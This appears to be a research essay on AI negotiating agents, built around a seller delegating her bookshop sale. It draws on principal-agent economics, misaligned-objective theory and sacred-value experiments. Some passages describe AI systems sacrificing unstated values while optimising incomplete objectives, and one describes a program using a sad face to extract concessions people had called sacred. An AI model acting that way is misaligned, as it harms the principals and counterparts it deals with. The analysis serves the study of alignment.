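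Some omissions are harmless. Ana's agent also doesn't know that she cares about the name, but an informed agent would have given it up too, since keeping it costs the buyer more than it is worth to Ana. And a buyer who wanted experienced booksellers would keep the staff without being asked. An omission shrinks the joint gain only when the principal values the term more than it costs the counterpart.

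The omission also does not determine how the two sides divide what is left. If a price-only agent negotiated a price above 102, Ana would be better off than with the even split at 87. But at any price it reached, another deal would have given the two sides 9 more in total.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have studied a similar loss among people who work for pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

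In the simplest version of their model, an agent divides its attention among several tasks, and its personal cost depends only on the total attention it gives. The principal sees a noisy measure x of some of the work and pays a wage of αx + β, where α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. The agent puts its attention where an extra hour earns the most, so any positive bonus draws all of it away from tasks that nobody can measure.

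Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume the job is worthless without some of these qualities, and that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The best contract of this form then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't care how the hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes.

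Ana's sale still has value without the staff clause, so this extreme result doesn't apply to her. In the less extreme teaching example, the best bonus rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio in brackets is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit the measured task gains. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 15 and the ratio is 0.4, the expression is 4, compared with 10 if the ratio were zero, so the principal should reward the measured task much less. If work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the reward should be larger.

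Price and staff still compete when the negotiator is software, even though software needs no wage and its attention is not scarce in the way a teacher's is. Any euro the buyer concedes on price is one it won't spend on wages, so an instruction to get the highest possible price works much like a commission. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw the same lesson for AI: designers may do better to leave out a reward for an easily measured result if they can't reward other important ones. Ana might get a better deal by asking for "a fair price above 85" than by asking for the highest possible price.

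Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to two remedies that don't require better measurement. An employer can restrict what the agent may do. Ana, for example, could forbid her agent to drop any existing commitment without asking her. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This second remedy works poorly in bargaining, because if one agent handled price and another handled staff, neither could trade one for the other.

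### An incomplete list of attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a model without wages to study what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete objective. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's objective covers only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once.

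Ana's sale has the same structure, since the buyer will walk away unless

P + 6s + 10n ≤ 110

Price, staff and name all draw on the same 110. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Their proof generalizes the argument about the staff clause. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use what that frees up to raise an attribute in its objective.

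This outcome need not be bad, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when there are diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. When both conditions hold, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level, whichever optimisation method the machine uses. In the paper's example of a content recommender, optimising two of four attributes raises total utility at first, then lowers it.

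The loss from the staff clause is limited, because the worst outcome is that the staff lose their jobs. But contracts also contain open-ended terms, where the possible loss has no fixed limit. If the buyer asks Ana to pay for any defect found in the next twenty years, an agent that knows only about price would agree in exchange for one more euro on the price.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also advise a principal who can mention only a few attributes to choose those with the highest ratio of value to her to the room they use up under the constraint. For Ana, that ratio is 1 for price, 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 for the staff and 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 for the name. Their theorem covers small changes in continuous quantities, and a staff clause is all or nothing, but the ratios still give the right answer here. An agent told about price and the staff reaches the deal at 87, while one told about price and the name drops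 both clauses and sells at 97.5.

Another remedy is to have the agent leave every unmentioned attribute as it is. Ana's agent would then keep both the staff and the name, and the price would be 89.5, halfway between 85 and 94. She would value that deal at 112.5, more than the fully informed agent got her, because the clauses would not be open to negotiation and the buyer would bear their cost. But like any hard constraint, the rule can prevent a worthwhile sale, for instance to a buyer who values the shop at only 100.

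Ana could also revise the instructions as she sees drafts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the machine might be wasteful, the safest choice in their model is to switch it off at once. An agent that can sign a contract in seconds moves too fast unless it has to wait for Ana's approval.

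### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people can rarely write a complete list of their preferences. They compare an AI's objective to a contract, and economists have long accepted that contracts leave gaps. People can't think of every circumstance, drafting takes time, and some things they care about are too hard to describe or verify. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one a reward.

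Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between what principals can't express and what agents misunderstand. They expect the problem to be worse for home buyers, who may care about dozens of features, than for home sellers, who mostly want a high price quickly. Ana's case shows that this contrast doesn't always hold, because what matters to a seller depends on what she is selling and who has worked there.

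Human agents cope with gaps in a contract because law and custom supply terms it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot whose reward depends only on carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will knock it over. A person with the same written contract walks round the vase, knowing that breaking it would bring blame, a bill or a bad reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a way to consult such norms too.

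### When the agent can guess

They wrote in 2018, before language models had learned much about such norms from human writing. A current model may well infer that someone selling her late mother's bookshop probably cares about the staff. That undermines the first two results' assumption that anything missing from the agent's reward or objective carries no weight in its decisions.

*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) names this ability and defines it as meeting requirements that users expect but never state. For example, someone who silences their phone during a medical appointment may still want emergency calls to come through. *AURA* (2026) measured something similar with 100 questions that each had an unstated practical need behind them, as when a user asks where someone is to find out whether they are free. Agents that answered literally covered 22% of the hidden needs, as scored by another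 language model. Agents that first inferred the user's intent covered 80%, but agents without that step still covered 73%, so most of the improvement came from something other than explicit inference.

These questions had fairly standard hidden needs, and no counterpart was offering money to ignore them. The results show that an agent can consider what its user leaves out, but not that it would guess correctly or act on its guess in a negotiation.

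The bookshop example shows how accurate the agent's guess has to be. If the agent guesses that keeping the staff is worth g to Ana, it will bargain to keep them when g is above 6, which is what keeping them costs the buyer. An even split of the gains it perceives then gives a price of 94.5 − g/2. Any guess between 6 and 24 leaves Ana better off than price-only bargaining. At a guess of 30, the staff stay but the price falls to 79.5, and Ana values the deal at 94.5, less than she would get from price-only bargaining. If she doesn't care about the staff, a guess of 15 costs her 10.5.

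An agent with only general knowledge can infer what people like Ana usually want. It might guess that she cares about the staff, but it won't know that her mother's diaries are in the back office. Norms also vary with the situation. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, nobody minds a broken vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, unless the vase is sacred to the patients.

Wrong guesses can also affect people who never use an agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that agents' errors don't distort market prices if each consumer has little influence on prices and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Errors from unstated preferences probably won't average out. If thousands of sellers mention only price, their agents will all undervalue staff clauses, and market prices will form as if sellers didn't want job security.

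### The price of telling the agent

So far, more information has mostly helped Ana, but an agent that knows about an attachment can reveal it, and the counterpart can then demand a better price for honoring it. A buyer who knew that Ana would accept as little as 70 if the staff were kept could take the whole joint gain, whereas the price-only agent got her a gain of 12.5. Telling her agent about the staff therefore leaves her better off only if it can still sell for more than 82.5, which means keeping at least 37% of the larger joint gain.

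Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on contract theory to describe parties who leave a contingency out of a contract because raising it would reveal private information and weaken their bargaining position. They doubt that this reason applies to a designer instructing a machine, since the two don't bargain with each other. However, it does apply when the machine bargains with someone else.

An agent may reveal an attachment without mentioning it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one language model buy wireless headphones from a second, which offered five products priced from about $50 to $400. Some buyer agents received a description of a shopper, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no budget figure. Others received only a maximum budget and were told to keep it secret. The study ran 60 conversations for each kind of instruction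 at each of six spending levels from $50 to $500, for a total of 720. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

For agents with a description, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the intended spending level, and the average estimates ran from $88 to $510. For agents with a secret budget, the estimates rose by only $0.21, and the averages ran from $111 to $222. The pattern largely held when Alavi and Nozari removed all financial words from the descriptions (0.85) or deleted personal details from the finished conversations (0.93). The way the agents shopped revealed the shoppers' spending levels. The student's agent raised concerns about a $40 difference, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a $400 price.

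The study had no real shoppers. Alavi and Nozari chose the spending level that went with each description, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every role. It may recognise its own stereotypes more easily than another model's. The seller also never used the estimates to raise a price, so the experiment shows that information leaks but doesn't measure how much the leak would cost shoppers.

Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction in the prompt can stop this, because the agent reveals the shopper's means by representing the shopper well. As evidence, they report that deleting personal details afterwards made little difference. They did not test agents that were given a description and told to hide what it implied, and such an agent might learn to ask every seller the same questions. They propose changing the system instead, such as by adding an intermediary that turns the description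 into a generic request or by changing the persona between sessions. Each change makes the service less personal. For Ana, a generic request to sell a shop would hide her attachment to the staff by leaving it out.

### Agents that want something different

A principal might also give the agent preferences that differ from her own, an idea that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treats bargaining as tactical, with each side considering the expectations its actions create. Hadfield and Koh report that the work that followed commonly finds that a principal often does better with an agent who is less desperate for a deal.

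*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies company owners who choose how to pay their managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners pay managers more for extra output than it adds to profit, because a manager eager to expand can make a rival cut back. When firms compete on price, owners pay less than the extra profit, so even the direction of the useful distortion depends on the kind of competition. Uncertainty about costs makes the distortion smaller when firms choose quantities.

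Ana can use the same tactic. If she tells her agent that keeping the staff is worth 7 to her instead of 15, the agent will still keep them, but it will hold out for 91 instead of 87. The buyer can respond by telling its agent that keeping them costs 9 instead of 6. The table shows what the two principals really gain, assuming that the agents split the gains implied by their instructions equally.

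| Ana's instruction | Buyer's instruction | Staff stay? | Price | Ana's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (15) | True (6) | Yes | 87 | 17 | 17 |
| Understated (7) | True (6) | Yes | 91 | 21 | 13 |
| True (15) | Overstated (9) | Yes | 85.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| Understated (7) | Overstated (9) | No | 97.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Either side gains by distorting its instructions if the other is truthful. If both sides do this, the agents conclude that the clause isn't worth its cost, and the principals end up with the price-only deal. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a race to the bottom. Owners can shape a human manager's motives only to a limited extent, but principals may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences almost freely.

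The race isn't inevitable. If Ana expects the buyer to overstate its cost, she gains more by telling her agent the truth (15.5 instead of 12.5). Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts between principals and their agents, any Pareto-efficient outcome can become the only equilibrium. In theory, instructions that both sides can see could secure the deal at 87. But a prompt is usually private and easy to change, so the buyer has little reason to trust Ana's account of hers. Hadfield and Koh suggest that software agents might one day read each other's code, which would make such commitments easier to check.

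Faithful representation and the best outcome can therefore conflict, but Ana can benefit from the difference only if she knows roughly what the staff clause costs the buyer. If it costs the buyer 8, an agent that believes it is worth 7 to her will give it up. She can take that risk with the staff clause, which she would give up for enough money, but not with the diaries, because an agent that believes they have a modest price may sell them.

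## Experiments on values people refuse to sell

Adding money to an offer sometimes makes people like it less, but every formula so far assumes that it never makes the offer worse. Under a weighted sum the money improves the offer, and under a hard constraint it may make no difference. The Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* describes a *New Yorker* cartoon in which a dinner guest hands the host a $20 bill, explaining that he had meant to spend it on wine but ran out of time. Most people would find this highly inappropriate, even though the host could use the money to buy the same bottle or anything else for $20.

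### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured how strongly people object to buying and selling certain things. They asked students from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists, to judge 14 kinds of transaction. Five were routine trade-offs, in which money buys something ordinarily for sale, such as food or a lawyer's help. The other nine were taboo trade-offs, including payment for votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers built a seven-point index of outrage from the students' anger, their harsh judgments of anyone who would permit the deal, and their wish to shun or punish such people. Taboo trade-offs averaged 4.48 and routine ones 2.68. The libertarians, though there were only 12, barely objected to either kind, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of things that nobody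 will sell.

Reading the list also made some students keener to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half the students rated their keenness before reading the list, and half afterwards. Among liberals and conservatives, those who had already read it were about a point keener on a seven-point scale. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off leaves people feeling tainted and eager to reaffirm their values. They allow that the list may instead have made such markets look like a more serious political threat.

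A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or use the money for equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Some participants read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he agonised over it. The table gives the average outrage at the director.

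| What the director did | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Chose the money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chose between two boys | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of a decision-maker who deliberated for a long time when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him when he was weighing a child's life against money, even if he saved the child in the end. Similarly, Ana might resent an agent that answered a cash offer for her mother's diaries with "my client will consider it", even if it later refused. This is an extrapolation, because the participants judged a stranger, not someone who represented them.

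An agent that watches for hesitation may also miss a sacred value. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner compared taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs in two experiments and found that how difficult a decision is and how distressing it is follow different patterns. They argue that sacred values can make deciding easier, because people exclude them from trade-offs. If so, a quick, irritated answer from Ana would more likely mean that the agent has asked about something she won't sell, while a slow answer would more likely mean that she finds the choice hard.

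### Peace deals with a payment added

The students in those studies had little at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) put offers about a dispute to people living in it. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the Palestinian students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

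All the participants opposed compromise on the issues studied, but some ruled out any trade, however great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues called them moral absolutists. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on the question of giving up land, 54% of the students on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

Each survey contained two experiments, each with three versions of a deal that would create a Palestinian state beside Israel. A third of the participants, chosen at random, judged the basic deal. Another third judged that deal with money or another practical benefit added. The rest judged the basic deal with a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something sacred to it without making the deal more useful to the participant.

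| Participants | Main demand in the basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally renounces its claim to a sacred right over the West Bank |
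| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's historic right to the land |
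| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its claim to a sacred right over the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as legitimate |

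The added benefit softened opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as a bargaining textbook would predict. Absolutists reported more anger and disgust, and more support for violent opposition, when the deal included the added benefit than when it did not. Settlers, students and refugees all showed this pattern. In two of the six deals the added benefit was peace and security, so the effect does not seem to be confined to cash.

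The symbolic concessions reduced absolutists' anger in all three groups. They also reduced support for violence among refugees and among settlers, though the evidence for settlers was weaker. The odds that a student would react with intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The odds that a settler would intensely support violence fell by about three quarters.

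These concessions did not make participants more confident that the deals would be carried out peacefully, so the concessions did not work by making the deals look more workable. Some concessions had no practical effect. The first settler deal already kept refugees out of Israel, for example, so when Palestinians renounced the right of return they gave up only the claim. But the deals were hypothetical, and participants who were less angry at a deal would not necessarily have accepted it.

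Dehghani, Atran and colleagues tested threats as well as payments in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010). In an online survey, they asked 1,418 Iranians about a nuclear energy programme and 579 about a nuclear weapons programme. Under the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. In one variant, the United Nations would also give Iran $40 billion, and in another it threatened further sanctions if Iran refused. About one in seven participants said that Iran should not stop its programme no matter how great the benefits.

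Adding a payment or a threat to the energy deal lowered these people's approval of it and raised the anger they expected among Iranians. The two additions had similar effects, so the researchers pooled them. Suspicion that the deal was meant to mislead Iranians did not explain the result. An agent that responds to a refusal to sell by threatening to walk away may therefore do as badly as one that raises its bid.

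The effect did not appear for nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues think energy matters more to national and religious identity, and their participants' other answers fit that explanation. But only 75 people in the weapons group held the programme sacred, and the direct comparison between energy and weapons was inconclusive. The fall in approval of the energy deal was not strong evidence either, since it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. *What Sustains Wars* concludes from such research that business-like negotiation would probably fail in intractable conflicts. The Iranian results are a reason for more caution, because people who gave the same absolute answer about the two programmes did not clearly react to money in the same way.

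### Refusals that give way

Both surveys identified sacred values by asking people whether any benefit could be great enough to justify giving the value up. In other experiments, people often took back their answer.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on values that people say they won't trade for any benefit. In the first, an interviewer asked 50 students about acts such as felling an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by children. The students called 57% of these acts unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When asked for a benefit that would justify the act, they could think of one in about half of those cases, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals. The same request had a larger effect in a later online experiment. Among people asked to do this for half of the acts, absolute refusals fell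 from 48% to 34% for those acts and stayed almost the same for the rest.

Most of the counterexamples in that experiment involved trading like for like, such as some lives for more lives or one species for several. So the people who gave way were mostly accepting tragic trade-offs, which Tetlock's participants also tolerated, rather than agreeing to sell a value.

People also refused less firmly when harm was unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few consumers or wipe out a wild species, among other harms. Some said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm at all. Yet when the benefit was certain, even these participants approved it in 43% of cases if the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with 7.5% if it was one in ten. In another experiment, the amount of harm also affected people's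 answers, although Baron's earlier theory of protected values predicted that it would not. Ana might similarly refuse any payment for the diaries but accept a slight risk of losing them.

People are also slow to see that their absolute values can conflict. Participants in one experiment imagined themselves as the US president and had to choose which of two programmes to cut, after calling both untouchable. In about two thirds of cases, they did not think it immoral to cut either one. But in 23% of cases, they said that such choices could always be avoided, about twice as often as for ordinary programmes. Ana might likewise give her agent two absolute conditions without considering that a buyer could make her choose between them.

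Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held" and suggest that negotiators use similar questions, but they also say their results do not predict behaviour. Their participants were answering a researcher with no stake in the reply, and most of the issues were remote from their lives. A buyer who asked Ana to imagine circumstances in which she might part with the diaries would have an obvious motive.

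In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) point out that a negotiator who calls an issue sacred may mean it, may be using the word as a tactic, or may hold a "pseudo-sacred" value, which they trade under some conditions but not others. A pseudo-sacred claim need not be a lie. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management*, people's resolve can waver without their realising it.

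Tenbrunsel and colleagues had 212 business students negotiate in pairs over four sacred groves, with one student playing a logging company and the other a Native American tribe. Before the meeting, some students wrote a passionate essay about the principles at stake, while others planned their approach. Pairs that failed to agree would go to court. In some pairs, both sides had a 25% chance of losing there, which gave them strong alternatives to a deal, and in the rest both had a 75% chance.

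With strong alternatives, 21% of the pairs that had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4% of the others, or about five pairs against one. Those who had written about principles also liked and trusted their counterparts less. With weak alternatives, every pair that had written about principles reached agreement, while 8% of the others failed to, a difference that could easily be chance. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that people stand on principle when they have strong alternatives.

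Their design builds in some of that flexibility. The tribe's score sheet deducted 800 points for each grove cut down and added 400 for each school or other educational facility the company paid for, so two facilities made up for a grove. Few people who really held the land sacred would accept such a sheet. When the tribe's alternative to a deal was weak, going to court carried an expected loss of 2,600 points, more than the 2,400 for losing three groves, so a negotiator might give up three groves to save the fourth. Someone with a wholly sincere attachment to the land could make that tragic trade-off.

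*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that most research has looked at low stakes, and that people must defer less to sacred values as the stakes rise, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. The settlers and refugees faced enormous stakes and still objected to payment, but they lost nothing by saying no in a survey. Neither kind of study shows how often people would keep refusing a real deal when refusing meant a large loss.

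### Anger and sorrow from a computer

The emotion a counterpart shows can also affect whether people concede something sacred. Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) tested this in *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, using a computer program as the counterpart. The 332 participants in their first experiment imagined that an earthquake had cut off their town and that they had to share an aid package with another family. The package held three packs each of medicine, water, food and money, and both families had a sick baby. The program made everyone the same series of proposals, but at set points it showed some participants an angry face and others a sad one.

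Before they started, 44% of the participants said that giving up the medicine was wrong no matter how great the benefits. The table shows the average number of packs of medicine participants gave up between their first and last offers.

| Participant's view of the medicine | Facing anger | Facing sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Sacred | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Not sacred | 0.48 | 0.24 |

People who saw the medicine as an ordinary good conceded more to anger, though that difference was of borderline significance. Those who held it sacred conceded almost nothing to anger. A second experiment with 72 students added a neutral face and counted concessions on any item a student held sacred. These concessions averaged 0.64 packs for the sad face, 0.24 for the neutral one and 0.17 for the angry one. The results for the neutral and angry faces did not differ reliably, which suggests that sadness encouraged concessions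 more than anger prevented them.

Dehghani and colleagues speculate that symbolic concessions work for a similar reason, by expressing sympathy. The effects were small, though, at well under one pack out of three in an imagined emergency, and they may not carry over from a face on a screen to the text that most agents send. It is also uncomfortable that a program with no sick child, by looking sad, got medicine from people who had just said they would not trade it. Ana may not want her agent to bargain that way, in which case she would have to tell it.

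### Answering a refusal

Suppose Ana tells the buyer that the shop's name is not for sale. The buyer's agent can't tell whether she holds the name sacred, is bluffing, or would let it go if she had to. An agent that maximises a weighted sum will probably raise its offer, because in its model more money can only help. In the peace-deal experiments, adding money increased anger among absolutists.

The agent can estimate what such a mistake would cost. (Figures are in thousands of euros.) With the staff kept, a sale has a joint gain of 32 if the name stays and 34 if it goes. Buying out the name therefore adds at most 2, while an insult that ends the talks loses 32. If the claim is equally likely to be sacred or not, and a seller who doesn't hold the name sacred will always take the money, a cash offer is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 16 of the sellers who do hold it sacred would walk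 away:

½ × 2 > ½ × q × 32, so q < 1/16

Here q is the chance that a cash offer ends the talks with a seller who holds the name sacred. For the other buyer, who would lose 45 by keeping the name, no deal that keeps it can benefit both sides. That buyer's agent has little to lose by raising the subject, but it still has reason not to start with a price.

The agent could ask Ana what she wants to preserve by keeping the name. In *Negotiating the Sacred*, Shapiro (2019) advises negotiators to separate sacred issues from secular ones, respect the other side's account of what is sacred, work within its worldview and break the matter into solvable problems. If Ana is thinking of customers who know the shop by its name, she might be satisfied if the sign said "formerly" and the old name for a year. If she is thinking of her mother, the buyer could offer to name the reading room after her, exchanging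 one form of remembrance for another. A bluffing seller can also give moving answers, and none of these experiments tested whether such questions distinguish sincere claims from tactical ones.

Ana's own agent is better placed to learn what she would trade, because she has no reason to bluff to it. Before the negotiation, it can ask, without mentioning a price, whether she would lend the diaries, let someone copy them or accept a small risk to them. It can also ask, "Is there anything that would make you willing to let the name go?", which lets her bring up money herself. If she does, the agent learns that the name is probably tradeable without having suggested selling it.

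An agent that knows not to offer cash needs other things to offer. If it searches only over price, staff and name, it won't find an apology or an act of recognition, so someone has to add these to its list of possible moves. For example, the buyer could write to Ana about what her mother built, put up a plaque, or invite the old customers to an evening in her mother's memory before the shop reopens. Some commentators advise negotiators to avoid sacred questions or leave them until last, but Gibson argues that ritual, handled well, has great potential to break an impasse.

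Such gestures cost little money, but an agent that offers them too readily could concede something its principal holds sacred. In the peace deals, Palestinian recognition of the Jewish people's historic right was a concession meant to reduce settlers' opposition, but almost the same recognition was a painful demand for Palestinian students. An agent therefore needs its principal's approval for the particular statement, and a general instruction to be conciliatory is not enough.

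The effect of an apology also depends on who makes it. Ginges and colleagues quote the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad, who said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948" before any talks about the right of return. The former Israeli general Isaac Ben Israel wanted to feel that Hamas had recognised Israel as a Jewish state. Both wanted the words to come from their adversary. If the buyer's agent wrote Ana a warm letter that the buyer had never read, she would have no reason to believe it and might reasonably take offence. The agent can suggest and draft a letter, but the buyer should approve it and preferably sign it.

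Ana's agent can pass on the buyer's letter and thank the buyer, but it shouldn't conclude from this gesture that she will now give up the name. Her instructions predate the letter, so only she can say whether it has changed her mind.

The agent also needs a rule for cash offers for the diaries. The hospital experiment suggests refusing them immediately. Ana may still be entitled to hear about an offer, since a human agent would owe her candour, but hearing about it might upset her. She could decide at the start whether to hear about such offers as they arrive, in a summary afterwards, or not at all.

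The main experiments don't show how delegation would change Ana's reaction, because participants judged the deals or bargained themselves, and the only software involved acted as the other party. Ana might mind an offensive offer less if her agent had already turned it down. She might also object to software discussing her mother's diaries with a stranger, whatever it said.

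## Experiments on fairness, relationships and treatment in human bargaining

Ana won't sell the diaries, but she might give up some fairness or goodwill for a better price. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how much fairness and goodwill matter to people who bargain for themselves, and whether these still matter after the deal is signed.

### What negotiators say mattered

For *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) first asked 103 people to describe one business and one personal negotiation from the past year and list everything that had mattered to them in each. The group included MIT undergraduates, members of the public from around Boston, and union and management negotiators. The terms of the deal made up 47% of the entries, but only 17.5% of entries concerned terms that were easy to quantify, such as money or delivery time. Other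 entries were about respect, saving face or doing the right thing.

How often people mentioned something was a poor guide to how much it mattered to them. Participants rated the importance of each entry from 1 to 7. For business deals, those who listed both terms and other concerns rated the two nearly equally on average (5.38 and 5.31). Moral and religious concerns made up only about 1% of all entries but averaged 6.7 in business negotiations. An agent that interviews Ana for five minutes may therefore hear a lot about the price without learning what she would rate highest.

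These lists record only what people remember and are willing to write down. Someone who mainly wanted to win might write "fairness" instead. Curhan and colleagues used a confidential questionnaire to reduce this problem, but confidentiality can't remove it.

They then put examples of these concerns on 40 cards and had 15 members of Harvard's Program on Negotiation sort them into piles. A statistical analysis of the piles produced four groups. The researchers drafted more than 60 questions about these groups, tried them on 141 students and kept the best 16. Answers from another 272 students fitted the same four groups. The resulting questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, has four questions on each group, answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

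| Part | Sample question | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Did you feel like you forfeited or 'lost' in this negotiation?" | Satisfaction with the terms, balance between the sides, legitimacy |
| Self | "Did you behave according to your own principles and values?" | Losing face, feeling competent, behaving appropriately |
| Process | "Do you feel your counterpart(s) listened to your concerns?" | Consideration, fairness, ease of reaching agreement |
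| Relationship | "Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart(s)?" | Overall impression, satisfaction with the relationship, foundation for the future |

None of the inventory's 16 questions is about outsiders, although effects on outsiders were the fourth most common kind of concern in the business negotiations. If the staff lost their jobs, Ana's score would fall only indirectly, perhaps through her answer about her own principles. Some researchers now use the inventory to score AI agents, so their scores also don't directly measure effects on outsiders.

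### What the scores predict

Curhan and colleagues tested whether subjective value simply reflects the terms, because people who get a good deal might feel good about everything. They had 104 business students at MIT negotiate a sale of recycling equipment, scored in points. The students' points correlated only weakly with how they felt about their outcome (0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match) and had no reliable correlation with their feelings about themselves, the process or the relationship. The students had little basis for judging their outcome, since a negotiator rarely learns what the other side would have accepted.

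Weeks later, the students rated three earlier counterparts as possible teammates for a graded exercise. A difference of one standard deviation in subjective value was associated with a difference of 0.42 standard deviations in the rating. For points, the figure was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sides' points and subjective value together explained only 15% of the variation in the ratings.

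*Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) studied people who had negotiated job offers. A year later, those who had reported higher subjective value were more satisfied with their job and pay, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these, including satisfaction with pay. The survey measured intentions to leave, so it doesn't show how many people actually left.

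It also doesn't show that a pleasant negotiation made people happier at work. An employer that treats candidates well probably treats employees well too, which could explain both the pleasant negotiation and the later satisfaction. A cheerful temperament could also raise both scores, although subjective value in the MIT exercise did not correlate significantly with any of the six personality traits the researchers measured.

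*The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) had people negotiate in two rounds. Those with higher subjective value after the first round reached better terms in the second, both for themselves and for the two sides together. This held even after the researchers controlled for the first-round terms, so it wasn't only that people who got good terms once got them again. But the study measured subjective value and didn't manipulate it, so people who are good at building rapport might have had both higher subjective value in the first round and better terms in the second.

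One negotiation may also affect the next for other reasons. In experiments reported in *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange* (Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues, 2015), earlier exchanges that had gone well or badly changed people's feelings, motives and opening bargaining positions.

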